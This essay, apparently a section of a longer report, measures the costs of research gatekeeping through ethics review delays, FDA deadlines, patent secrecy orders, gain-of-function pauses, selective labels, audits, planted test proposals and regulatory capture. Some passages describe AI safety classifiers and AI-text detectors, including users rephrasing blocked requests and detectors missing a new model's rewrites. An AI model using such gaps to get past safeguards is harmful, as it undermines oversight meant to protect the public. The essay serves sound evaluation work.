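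ISIS-2 shows the harm a consent rule might do, but the Australian critique has better figures on the time a committee spends reading a proposal. In New South Wales in 2012, ethics review took 77 days on average. The committee held the application for 45 of those days and the researchers held it for 32, presumably while they made changes the committee had asked for. Counting all 77 days as waste assumes that those changes were worthless.

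Review also causes no deaths if the project would not have started sooner without it. Whitney and Schneider say researchers once sought approval while still working out the details of a study. Boards then began to ask for finished plans, down to the wording of newspaper advertisements, so review had to come after the other preparations instead of alongside them.

Whitney later made a stronger claim in a book. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the stricter American system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands by stopping life-saving studies. Both numbers are equally hard to establish because the people oversight saves and the people who die as a result of it are anonymous. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, concluded that multi-site trials probably suffer when each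 local board reviews them separately. They also found that the United States had no mechanism for gathering systematic evidence on how review affects research.

### Faster drug review and single drugs

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated the effects of both kinds of error at the FDA. It estimated that the industry fees introduced in 1992 sped up access to drugs enough to save the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years (a life-year is one more year of life for one person). It put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 life-years at most. A revised version appeared in a journal as *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008).

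Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of getting drugs to market sooner and converted it into life-years, so the gain is not a count of patients who survived. Philipson and Sun report a gain of $18–31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6–16.6 billion. The gains and the lower safety cost match the life-year figures if a life-year is worth $100,000, but the higher safety cost implies a value of about $300,000.

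The result depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life-year. At $100,000 per life-year, faster review gained at least three times as much as it lost. At $300,000, the loss triples but the gain stays the same because it was originally measured in dollars, so the lowest estimate of the gain barely exceeds the loss.

Philipson and colleagues call their estimate of the loss an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to faster review and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Both assumptions raise the estimate, but it also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with newly discovered risks, and Carpenter and colleagues found more severe warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline. Faster review probably did more good than harm, but the margin is less certain than the life-year figures suggest.

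The delay formula is easy to apply to a single drug, but it can be misused. If, for illustration, propranolol would have prevented 1,000 American deaths a year, its lag of more than seven years behind Britain led to about 7,000 deaths. The same calculation for the heart drug practolol in 1972 would have counted the patients who went without it but left out its side effects, which had not yet been discovered.

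### Wartime secrecy orders

Wartime secrecy orders on patents are a closer precedent for research that is itself dangerous to share than medical trials and drugs, which are poor guides. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) measured how these orders affected later invention.

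From 1940 to 1945 the office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. An order suspended the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention, with a fine or prison as the penalty. The inventor could offer the invention to the government but could not appeal the order. Any one of four agencies could trigger an order, but lifting one early required all four to agree and took two to six months. In November 1945 the office cancelled almost all of the orders at once.

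Gross compared firms by how many of their wartime patent applications were put under secrecy orders. When the orders covered all of a firm's applications in a field, its chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 fell by about 27 percentage points more than when they covered almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60, more than ten years after the orders ended. It was wider for firms without a government research contract, and widest for firms with few earlier patents. Firms with a contract, which had the government as a customer, showed no clear effect.

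Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it is more likely that they cut research, because large firms are usually the ones that switch to trade secrets, and the effect was strongest among small firms.

The orders also held back inventions that built on the secret ones. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited by any later patent than those filed in 1940, relative to ordinary patents of the same age and field. The difference was concentrated in citing patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Follow-on work seems to have been delayed rather than prevented, so the delay formula is a reasonable way to estimate the loss from a temporary block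 of this kind. Sales at the chemical company Du Pont followed a similar pattern. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about 10% of those from ordinary patents, but the gap had closed by 1949.

Secrecy achieved its purpose, since new technical words from the secret patents did not spread through books and other patents until 1945. Gross could not establish how much it harmed American invention overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests the harm was limited, but the war affected every field too much for any to serve as a clean comparison.

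The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. The reviewers were looking for inventions that would help an enemy, and those inventions were often useful to others too. A gatekeeper for dual-use research may therefore set *R* too low if it assumes that the projects it refuses are of average value. The secrecy orders applied to finished inventions, but when a gatekeeper stops an experiment in advance, nobody learns whether it would have worked, so the loss is harder to trace.

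### Pauses on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. The pause lasted just over three years. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that NIH was lifting it and adding a layer of review for grants to fund such experiments.

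The second stoppage followed the executive order of May 5, 2025. In June, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would terminate or suspend dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers had until the end of that month to say whether their grants complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. NIH then suspended more than 40 awards.

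Few, if any, seem to have resumed. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science, reports that 40 are still on hold and that NIH has since suspended at least several more. About half of the 40 involve tuberculosis, which scientists do not usually expect to cause a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others puzzled researchers because they study human antibodies against deadly viruses and use no pathogen directly.

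The July 2026 policy, which permanently banned dangerous work, did not immediately release these projects. NIH said it would lift the suspension and process them once agencies had issued their guidance and the new review body existed. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage (until November 17) and 180 days in another (until mid-January 2027). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still described the flagged research as paused and listed no NIH guidance on the policy. By then the 2025 suspensions had lasted more than a year.

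The number of lives lost to such a delay is hard to estimate. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. Suppose each suspended tuberculosis study had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a treatment that cut those deaths by 1%. Delaying one study by a year would then lead to about 10 expected deaths, and delaying 20 would lead to about 200. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and an equally informed person might say 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, which would put the total for 20 studies anywhere from 2,000 deaths to 2. This estimate is shakier than one for ISIS-2, which had measured its drugs' effect on deaths, because a laboratory study of how a bacterium resists antibiotics is several uncertain steps away from a treatment.

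The estimate is still useful for comparing the two errors. If the suspended tuberculosis work really carries almost no risk of an outbreak, stopping it could be a mistake even if that causes only two expected deaths. Stopping an experiment that makes influenza spread between mammals could be justified even if it causes 2,000.

Critics of the policy worry at least as much about research that nobody will propose. Scientists and universities must check all their research for dangerous work, and violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. The penalty can apply even to researchers who fail to recognise and report a dangerous result they did not expect. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Science that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. Allen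 Segal of the American Society for Microbiology fears that broad reporting duties and severe penalties will together push scientists away from valuable work. Both were making predictions rather than reporting a measured fall in applications. Gross found that firms stayed out of affected fields long after the secrecy orders had ended, which makes the prediction plausible.

### Which way the estimates err

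Counting only projects already known to have succeeded inflates the estimated harm of delay. If 100 projects like the one at the start of this section were each delayed by six months, about five would succeed, and each of those five delays would appear in retrospect to have caused 500 deaths. The total is 2,500 deaths, or an average of 25 per project. Adding up the whole group gives the right answer, but presenting one success as typical overstates the deaths per project by a factor of 20. Whitney and Schneider avoid this mistake by proposing to total every successful trial in a year. A complete account would also subtract the harm that delays prevented.

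The figure is also too high if it assumes that nobody else would have done the work. If a rival team would have finished two months after the original date, the six-month delay causes about 8 deaths instead of 25. Rivals reduce the harm less when a gatekeeper stops a whole field, because they have to stop too. Estimates of a project's danger can be corrected in the same way, by counting only the risk that the project adds.

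Counting refused proposals but not deterred ones understates how much research a rule prevents, and can make a stricter rule look milder. Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals a year and refuses 10. After it tightens its rules, scientists submit only 150 because they hold back any that might be refused, and the funder refuses 5. Refusals have halved, but the funder now receives 50 fewer proposals a year.

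The estimates also leave out other losses. Whitney and Schneider's method covers only trials that reduced deaths, so it excludes most research on preventing diabetes or helping people stop smoking. Their ISIS-2 figure counts only Americans, but the trial also showed that aspirin alone reduced vascular deaths by 23%, and almost any country can afford aspirin.

For a famous drug, the errors that inflate the estimate probably outweigh those that lower it, and the published number is closer to an upper limit than to the harm an ordinary delay causes. The balance is much less clear for a whole review system, because proposals that were never submitted could outweigh everything else, and a committee that records only what it receives cannot count them.

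### What an AI gatekeeper could record

An AI gatekeeper could collect much of this information as it works, because every request passes through it. It could log each block, how long it lasted and what the person did next. A chatbot user might rephrase the question, accept an answer from a weaker model, ask for human review or give up. A grant applicant might change the experiment or take it to another funder. For grants, the log should separate the days an application waits for the gatekeeper from the days the applicant spends revising it, as the New South Wales figures do.

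A count of blocks can be badly misleading because it omits how much time each block wastes. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests. In 900 cases, the user rephrases and gets an answer within ten minutes, losing at most 150 hours in total. In each of the other 100, a researcher drops an analysis and loses a month's work, or about 160 hours. Those 100 blocks account for about 99% of the lost time. The 85% fall in Anthropic's biology fallbacks could therefore correspond to a much larger or much smaller fall in lost work.

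No software can log a question that nobody asks, but a developer can still look for deterrence. Users whose requests scored just above the cut-off will have asked for nearly the same things as users who scored just below it. If the blocked group asks far fewer biology questions over the next three months, the blocks probably put them off, though a follow-up survey would have to find out whether they abandoned the work or took it to a competitor. Gross could make a similar comparison because wartime records listed about 19,000 applications that officials had examined and decided not to make secret. A gatekeeper that wants to know its own effects should likewise keep its near misses. (Whether each block was right is a separate matter, and settling it takes audits of rejected cases.)

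Committees could keep such records too, but rarely have to. The 2026 pathogen policy requires its review body to publish a yearly report on its recommendations, but the report need not include how long each project waited or whether the researcher gave up. Fuller records would gather unpublished ideas and sensitive questions in one place, where they would be valuable to a thief or a rival. The gatekeeper could limit that risk by publishing only totals for each field and deleting the text of requests once it has coded the outcome.

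## Why a screen does not see its own false rejections

Even a complete log of blocked requests does not show which blocks were right. If a gatekeeper approves a dangerous project, the resulting harm may eventually expose the mistake. But when it rejects a project, nothing happens, whether the project was safe or dangerous. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes exist only for approved cases.

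*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial. Judges release the people they consider safest, so anyone who tests a prediction model on released defendants is testing it on the easier cases. As D'Amour points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), the data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve.

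When the outcomes of rejected proposals are unknown, the share of all proposals that are dangerous can be very uncertain. Suppose a gatekeeper approves 80% of proposals and 1% of those turn out to be dangerous. The dangerous share of all proposals could be as low as 0.8% if every rejected proposal was safe, or as high as 20.8% if every one was dangerous. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows this kind of range to a single figure only by assuming that approval did not depend on anything missing from the records, and that every kind of case had some chance of approval. A screen that always blocks a certain kind of research violates the second assumption. For that research, a model can only extrapolate from work that went ahead, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that the extrapolation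 may be wrong.

Comparing reviewers who approve at different rates provides some of the missing evidence. Suppose cases are assigned roughly at random to two reviewers, and one approves 90 out of 100 while the other approves 70. An auditor can have a model reject the 20 riskiest of the first reviewer's 90 approvals, then compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the second reviewer's 70, since all 140 outcomes are known. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction.

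*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. It estimated that an algorithm could cut jail populations by up to 42% with no increase in crime, which implies that judges were detaining many people who would have done no harm. But nobody can observe what would have happened to defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained. The approach also works only if bad outcomes are fairly common, but approved research almost never causes visible harm.

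### Apple tasting

Learning theorists have studied the same problem since at least 2000 under the name "apple tasting". A learner receives apples one at a time and can tell whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner discovers only the first kind. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an everyday example, since people seldom check the messages a filter has removed.

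They also describe two simple cases that show how lopsided the problem is. If exactly one kind of apple is rotten, the learner can taste everything, make one mistake and avoid that kind from then on. If exactly one kind is good, a learner that discards everything will never find it, and one that searches for it must taste many rotten apples first.

The earliest work on the problem, by Helmbold and colleagues, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a learner that always found out the truth would make at most *M*₊ false approvals and *M*₋ false rejections. Over *T* cases, a learner that sees only the outcomes of approved cases can keep its expected number of mistakes to

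*M*₊ + 2√(*T* *M*₋).

With five mistakes of each kind and 10,000 proposals, the limit rises from 10 mistakes to about 452. The rate still falls with experience, since the limit for a million proposals is about 4,477 mistakes, or 0.45% instead of 4.5%. But the learner has to approve some cases that it predicts are bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) adapts one of the original algorithms, which tastes a random selection of the apples it would otherwise have discarded.

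Later work has relaxed the conditions. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that such learning is possible without random choices. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which case to examine next, as an employer chooses whom to interview. For some families of rules, the number of mistakes then stays constant or grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. For others, it still grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, or in direct proportion to it. If no rule in the family fits the data perfectly, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best rule grows at least as fast as the square root.

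These results count all mistakes equally and assume that the learner survives every rotten apple. A gatekeeper for pandemic viruses can assume neither.

### How a screen tightens

Suppose a screen covers 50 kinds of research, and every project has a 2% chance of causing harm. The operator blocks a kind of research once at least 5% of its projects have caused harm. After ten projects of each kind, about nine kinds will have had a harmful project by chance. Their recorded harm rate is then at least 10%, so the operator blocks them.

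All 50 kinds of project had a true risk well below the limit. The nine blocked kinds will stay blocked, because no more of those projects go ahead, so their records will never change. The other 41 kinds keep producing outcomes, and bad luck may push some of them over the limit too.

The same thing happens if the operator adjusts a cut-off. Say the screen approves anything with a risk below 10%, which is correct when a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection. A project with a 6% risk then causes harm, as about 6 in 100 such projects will, and the operator lowers the cut-off to 5%, which would have stopped it. After a project with a 4% risk causes harm, the operator lowers the cut-off again, to 3%. Neither incident showed that the 10% cut-off was wrong, because using it means accepting some harm in return for the benefits of the other projects. But projects with risks between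 3% and 10% no longer go ahead, so the operator never gets evidence that most of them would have been harmless.

Retraining alone does not reveal a screen's false rejections. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, describes updating a model on accepted cases as the most common approach, and notes that it can be suboptimal because the outcomes of rejected cases are missing. The problem is worse if the developer labels past rejections as dangerous, because the screen then trains on its own decisions.

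*Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves a similar result for demand forecasts. Suppose a shop's daily demand is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 units. The manager stocks the average, 100, and ignores days when demand exceeds stock, because true demand on those days is unknown. The remaining days average 75. If the manager sets each new order halfway between the average of the days counted and the original average of 100, the order falls to 87.5. Only days with demand of 50 now count, so the next order is 75. In this example the order then stays at 75, a quarter below average demand.

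Operators can break the loop on purpose, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier after users complained. These complaints are useful, but they show which rejections annoyed people, and those aren't necessarily the wrong ones.

Inconsistent human decisions sometimes expose false rejections by accident. When a tired recruiter interviews an unpromising candidate, for example, the interview can show whether rejecting that candidate would have been a mistake. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) argues from a study of résumé screening that an algorithm can correct the bias in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough, and that it otherwise preserves the bias or makes it worse. If a funder replaces a dozen disagreeing reviewers with one consistent classifier, it loses these accidental experiments and has to run deliberate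 ones.

### Reviewing a sample of rejections again

The most direct test is to give experts a random sample of rejected proposals without telling them the original decisions. The auditor should mix in some approved proposals and remove every score so that the experts cannot guess those decisions. The experts should estimate how likely each project is to be dangerous, and the auditor should compare their estimates with the gatekeeper's threshold. Asking only whether a project is safe would be misleading, because a project that is probably safe can still exceed the threshold.

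Suppose 80 of 400 sampled rejections turn out to have been safe enough to approve. The false-rejection share is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 percentage points. A sample of 400 is enough whether the gatekeeper rejected 5,000 proposals or five million. This is a share of rejections, however, and not of all safe work. If the gatekeeper rejected 500 of 10,000 proposals, a 20% share would mean 100 false rejections, or about 1% of the safe proposals.

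Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of proposals in each direction, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 17%. The main burden is the time they need. At three hours a proposal, reading 400 rejections and 400 approvals takes 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

A real example comes from Medicare Advantage, the private health insurance offered within the US public scheme that mainly serves older people. Its plans often require approval before treatment. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 250 denials from 15 large insurers. It estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or about 1,631 of the 12,273 that these insurers denied in one week.

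The audit also uncovered causes of errors. In one payment case from a parallel sample, an insurer found that its software had failed to send a claim for manual review, and that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. Faults like this are easy to fix once somebody finds them.

The 13% may be somewhat low. Experts checked the insurers' stated reasons, so they knew the requests had been denied. If a doctor judged a denied treatment necessary, a panel of three had to agree, but no panel was required if the doctor judged it unnecessary.

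### Why successful appeals mislead

Appeals probably give a misleading estimate of how many rejections are wrong, though they may be easier to collect than a random audit. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those. If the appealed denials were representative, about four in five of all denials would be wrong. The HHS Office of Inspector General found a similar reversal rate of about 75% for 2014–2016, but its random audit of 2019 denials found that 13% of the denied requests met the coverage rules. The years and cases differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

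People who appeal are more likely than those who don't to have a strong case, a persistent doctor and time to spare. Appeals reversed about 9% of all denials in 2024, while 88.5% were never appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong denials could still have been anywhere from 9% to 98%.

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that the original request may have lacked a required document. Among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, reversal rates in 2025 ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene. The rules for appeals may also affect reversal rates. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials, compared with 43% for plans on the federal insurance marketplace. An independent body automatically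 reviews any denial that a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds on appeal, which may encourage insurers to consider appeals more carefully.

A junior scientist without a supportive department may never appeal a rejection, and a chatbot user may just close the window. A gatekeeper should read the appeals it receives for signs of faults, but it should not treat the share that succeed as its error rate.

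### Parallel runs and real outcomes

A gatekeeper can test a new screen by having it score live proposals while the old system still makes every decision. Experts can then judge the cases where the two systems disagree. The test requires little beyond computing and expert time, and it doesn't affect any applicant's outcome.

The study of Indian grant proposals by Nagarajappa and colleagues is close to such a trial, although the committee had already decided. The keyword rules and the language model disagreed on 314 of the 959 proposals. The two screens' error totals imply that the committee sided with the keyword rules in 201 of those cases and with the language model in 113. The totals also imply that both screens were wrong about 70 of the 645 proposals on which they agreed. An auditor who read only the disagreements would miss all 70, so the audit in a parallel run should include a random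 sample of agreements.

Neither expert review nor a parallel run shows what a rejected project would have achieved. A gatekeeper can sometimes find out by following projects that go ahead with another funder or in another country. Of these methods, only this one shows what the research was worth without the gatekeeper approving it. But the projects that go ahead elsewhere are probably better or better connected than the rest, and researchers may have made them safer after the rejection. The samples are also small: if 60 of 200 rejected projects went ahead elsewhere and none caused harm, the gatekeeper could conclude only that the risk of harm per project was probably below 5%.

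Random approval avoids that selection. The gatekeeper approves a few projects by lottery from those it would have rejected, then records what happens. Suppose a false rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a false approval as a loss of 9, and the screen estimates that a certain kind of work has a 12% risk of causing harm. Approving a project then has an expected loss of 1.08 and rejecting it 0.88, so approving 100 by lottery has an expected loss 20 higher than rejecting them all. If the risk is really 3%, about three of the projects will cause harm instead of 12, and the gatekeeper will learn that it should approve such work. Each later approval then has an expected loss 0.70 lower than a rejection.

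Random approval is indefensible for catastrophic risks and belongs only in tiers where the worst outcome is limited and reversible. Suppose 100 projects each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic, which would be about a million times as bad as losing one safe project. Approving them all creates a 1% chance of a pandemic, with an expected loss equal to about 10,000 safe projects. In the other 99% of cases, the gatekeeper sees 100 harmless projects and can conclude only that the risk per project is probably below 3%, which is 300 times the actual risk.

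### Planted proposals and missed danger

Audits of approvals have the same weakness. Suppose experts reread 300 approved proposals and find nothing dangerous. If 1% of approvals were dangerous, the chance of drawing 300 safe ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The audit therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous share is below about 1%. For any sample with no dangerous cases, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

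| Random sample | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| **100 rejections** | 20 safe enough to approve | 12% to 28% |
| **400 rejections** | 80 safe enough to approve | 16% to 24% |
| **300 approvals** | None dangerous | 0 to 1% |
| **3,000 approvals** | None dangerous | 0 to 0.1% |
| **57,000 approvals** | None dangerous | 0 to 1 in 19,000 |

In the example from the start, the screen clears 9,491 proposals a year, and about 1 in 19,000 of them is dangerous. Experts would have to reread every cleared proposal for six years to confirm that rate, even if they recognised every danger. A review of a few hundred files can therefore measure overcaution well, but not missed danger.

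Planted proposals can fill that gap. A tester writes proposals with known answers and submits them through the normal route, without telling the people who run the screen which ones they are. If the screen stops 95 of 100 dangerous planted proposals, its catch rate on them is 95%, give or take about 4 points. A hundred proposals are enough for this estimate because all of them are dangerous, whereas a random sample of approvals contains almost none. Unlike the published refusal tests of chatbots, planted proposals can also test the referral process and the human reviewers.

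The tester should also plant harmless proposals that look alarming. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A screen that rejects a disguised version of that project is probably rejecting similar real proposals.

Planted tests take a lot of experts' time, and the dangerous ones could help an attacker if they leaked. Testers can reduce that risk by leaving out workable methods or using hazards that are already public. A harder problem is that the tests cover only dangers that somebody thought of. They also measure the share of dangerous work that gets through, but not how much dangerous work exists. With a 5% miss rate, a screen misses one dangerous project every two years if applicants submit 10 a year, and five a year if they submit 100.

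### When a new model arrives

A good test result can quickly go out of date. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) examines detectors of AI-written text, which some journals and conferences now use on submissions. In 2026 one leading conference rejected 178 submissions without review after a commercial detector analysed them.

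Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors to recognise the rewrites, setting each one to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. For 20 of the models, they tested a detector trained only on the same company's earlier models. These detectors caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, compared with more than 99% for the previous Meta model.

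An operator watching for complaints would not have noticed the failure, because the detector still flagged about 1% of human-written abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno could see it only because they knew who had written each text, just as a tester knows the correct answer to a planted proposal. They found the same pattern in the commercial detector, which wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

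Updating the detectors brought back the trade-off between missing rewrites and wrongly flagging human writing. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught almost every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. One detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed about a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Detectors trained on new models could also fail on old ones, so an update needs testing on both. The failures largely tracked differences in word frequency between models, so a sample of a new model's writing could give early warning.

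These detectors detect authorship rather than danger, and a screen that responds to scientific content should be less sensitive to a change in writing style. But developers often train danger classifiers on requests written by a language model, and AI-redesigned proteins escaped DNA screening software until companies updated it. A gatekeeper should therefore repeat its planted tests after each major model release, not just once a year. Twenty planted texts are enough to detect a sudden collapse, because a screen with a 99% catch rate would usually catch all 20, while one that had fallen to 3.8% would catch about one.

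## Regulatory capture at the FDA

Audits and planted proposals can show how often a gatekeeper errs, but not who benefits from the errors. If the same companies or politicians keep benefiting, the gatekeeper may be captured. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about how common capture is, and the FDA's record shows how hard it is to prove.

### Who gains from a rule

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because they have more reason to fight over it than the public does. Suppose a rule that keeps new competitors out of a drug market costs 100 million patients $2 each a year and earns five established companies $30 million each. Patients lose $50 million more than the companies gain, but each company can afford lobbyists to defend the rule, while a patient has little reason to spend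 an afternoon opposing it to save $2.

Capture can therefore make rules stricter. A company with 20 drugs can afford a $100 million trial that may bankrupt a start-up with one, so an established company might welcome a demanding FDA. Capture can also loosen rules, since almost every company saves money if inspectors stop enforcing a safety standard. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss call the first kind entry-barrier capture and the second corrosive capture. They write that the early theorists worried mainly about entry barriers, while recent complaints are mostly about corrosion.

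Stigler's argument suggests that an industry gets whatever it wants. In 1976 Sam Peltzman explained why it usually gets less. Suppose a politician sets a price and wants as much support as possible from both the industry and its customers. Let *v* be the support gained from each extra dollar of industry profit, *g* the extra profit from raising the price by a dollar, and *u* the support lost among customers. The politician keeps raising the price until

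*v* × *g* = *u*.

*g* is zero at the price a monopolist would choose, because a further small increase adds nothing to profit. Customers would still be angry, so the politician stops at a lower price. The price will be lower if customers are better organised.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added hidden information to the theory of regulatory capture in 1991. Suppose an official knows of a worrying trial result that Congress cannot see, and the company would gain *G* if the official kept quiet. A job offer or other favour is an inefficient way to pay someone, so each dollar the company spends is worth only *k* dollars to the official, with *k* less than 1. The company's best offer is therefore worth *kG* to the official. Congress can prevent the deal by using pay, promotion or the risk of punishment to make honesty worth more than *kG*. It can also restrict favours, which lowers *k*,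 or give officials less discretion over the company's profits, which lowers *G*.

### What would prove capture

One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for capture is an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railroads, because it would come to share the railroads' views. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only that a lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture, not that it happened.

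They also reject Stigler's method of working out a law's purpose from its effects. Almost any regulation helps somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss instead ask anyone alleging capture to do three things:

- define the public interest in a way that others could dispute and show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the interest of a particular group;
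- show that the group acted deliberately to cause the move, and plausibly caused a good part of it.

The policy must also favour the group consistently or repeatedly. Their definition refers to the regulated industry, but they accept that labour unions or activists could also capture a regulator. For the first requirement, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the laws Congress has passed. That works fairly well for the FDA, whose governing law requires evidence that drugs are safe and effective.

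Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose an honest drug agency would be worth $10 billion a year to the public. If industry influence cuts that to $7 billion, capture is weak, and the remedy is to reduce the influence. If the agency leaves the public $1 billion worse off than having no agency would, capture is strong, and the public should abolish or replace it. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulation is probably weakly captured and that they suspect strong capture is far less common.

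New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the standard exceptionally demanding and notes that Carpenter and Moss can hardly name a case that meets it without controversy. Their best candidate is the board that once controlled entry to the US airline industry, and even there they find intent hard to prove. They concede that the standard will miss some real capture. A journalist or legislator deciding whether to investigate can reasonably act on much less evidence, as long as nobody mistakes the suspicion for a finding.

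### How an honest regulator can favour large companies

The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas reported in 1990 that FDA regulation hurt small drug companies more than large ones. By Stigler's reasoning, this would be evidence that large companies had captured the agency. In the 2004 article "Protection without Capture", Carpenter answered this reasoning with a mathematical model of a regulator that learns about products as it reviews them. Such a regulator can favour large or early companies even if they have no influence over it.

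Suppose the regulator initially expects 12% of any company's drugs to prove harmful, and is about as confident as if it had seen 3 harmful drugs among 25. A large company then wins approval for 25 drugs, none of which proves harmful. The regulator's estimate for that company falls to 3 in 50, or 6%. If the cut-off is 10%, the regulator will approve the company's next drug but ask a newcomer with identical data for another trial.

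Early companies benefit for a different reason. The first treatment for a disease helps patients who have no alternative, so wrongly rejecting it does more harm than wrongly rejecting the fourth. If a false approval counts as a loss of 9 and a false rejection of the first drug as a loss of 3, the cut-off for approval is a 25% chance (3/12) that the drug is harmful. If a false rejection of the fourth drug counts as a loss of 1, its cut-off is 10%. A drug with a 15% chance of being harmful would be approved if it came first but not if it came fourth.

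Carpenter's argument shows only that favourable treatment is not enough to prove capture. The FDA could be learning honestly and still be captured. Safety records after approval offer a partial test. An honest regulator should accept about the same risk from large and small companies when their drugs offer similar benefits. If large companies' borderline approvals repeatedly turned out less safe than those of small companies, learning alone would be a poor explanation. However, borderline approvals are hard to identify, and a comparison of all approvals mixes them with the easy ones.

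### User fees and review deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA in return for review deadlines. By 2008 the agency aimed to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months, and on priority drugs within six months. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008.

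A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the money does not directly reward approval. Industry gains influence mainly because the fee law expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with companies before Congress renews the law. An agency that depends on the fees has a reason to agree to goals that companies like.

In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known test of whether the deadlines affect safety. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs, and counted the drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons or sold with a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. They reported such problems for 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that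 a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

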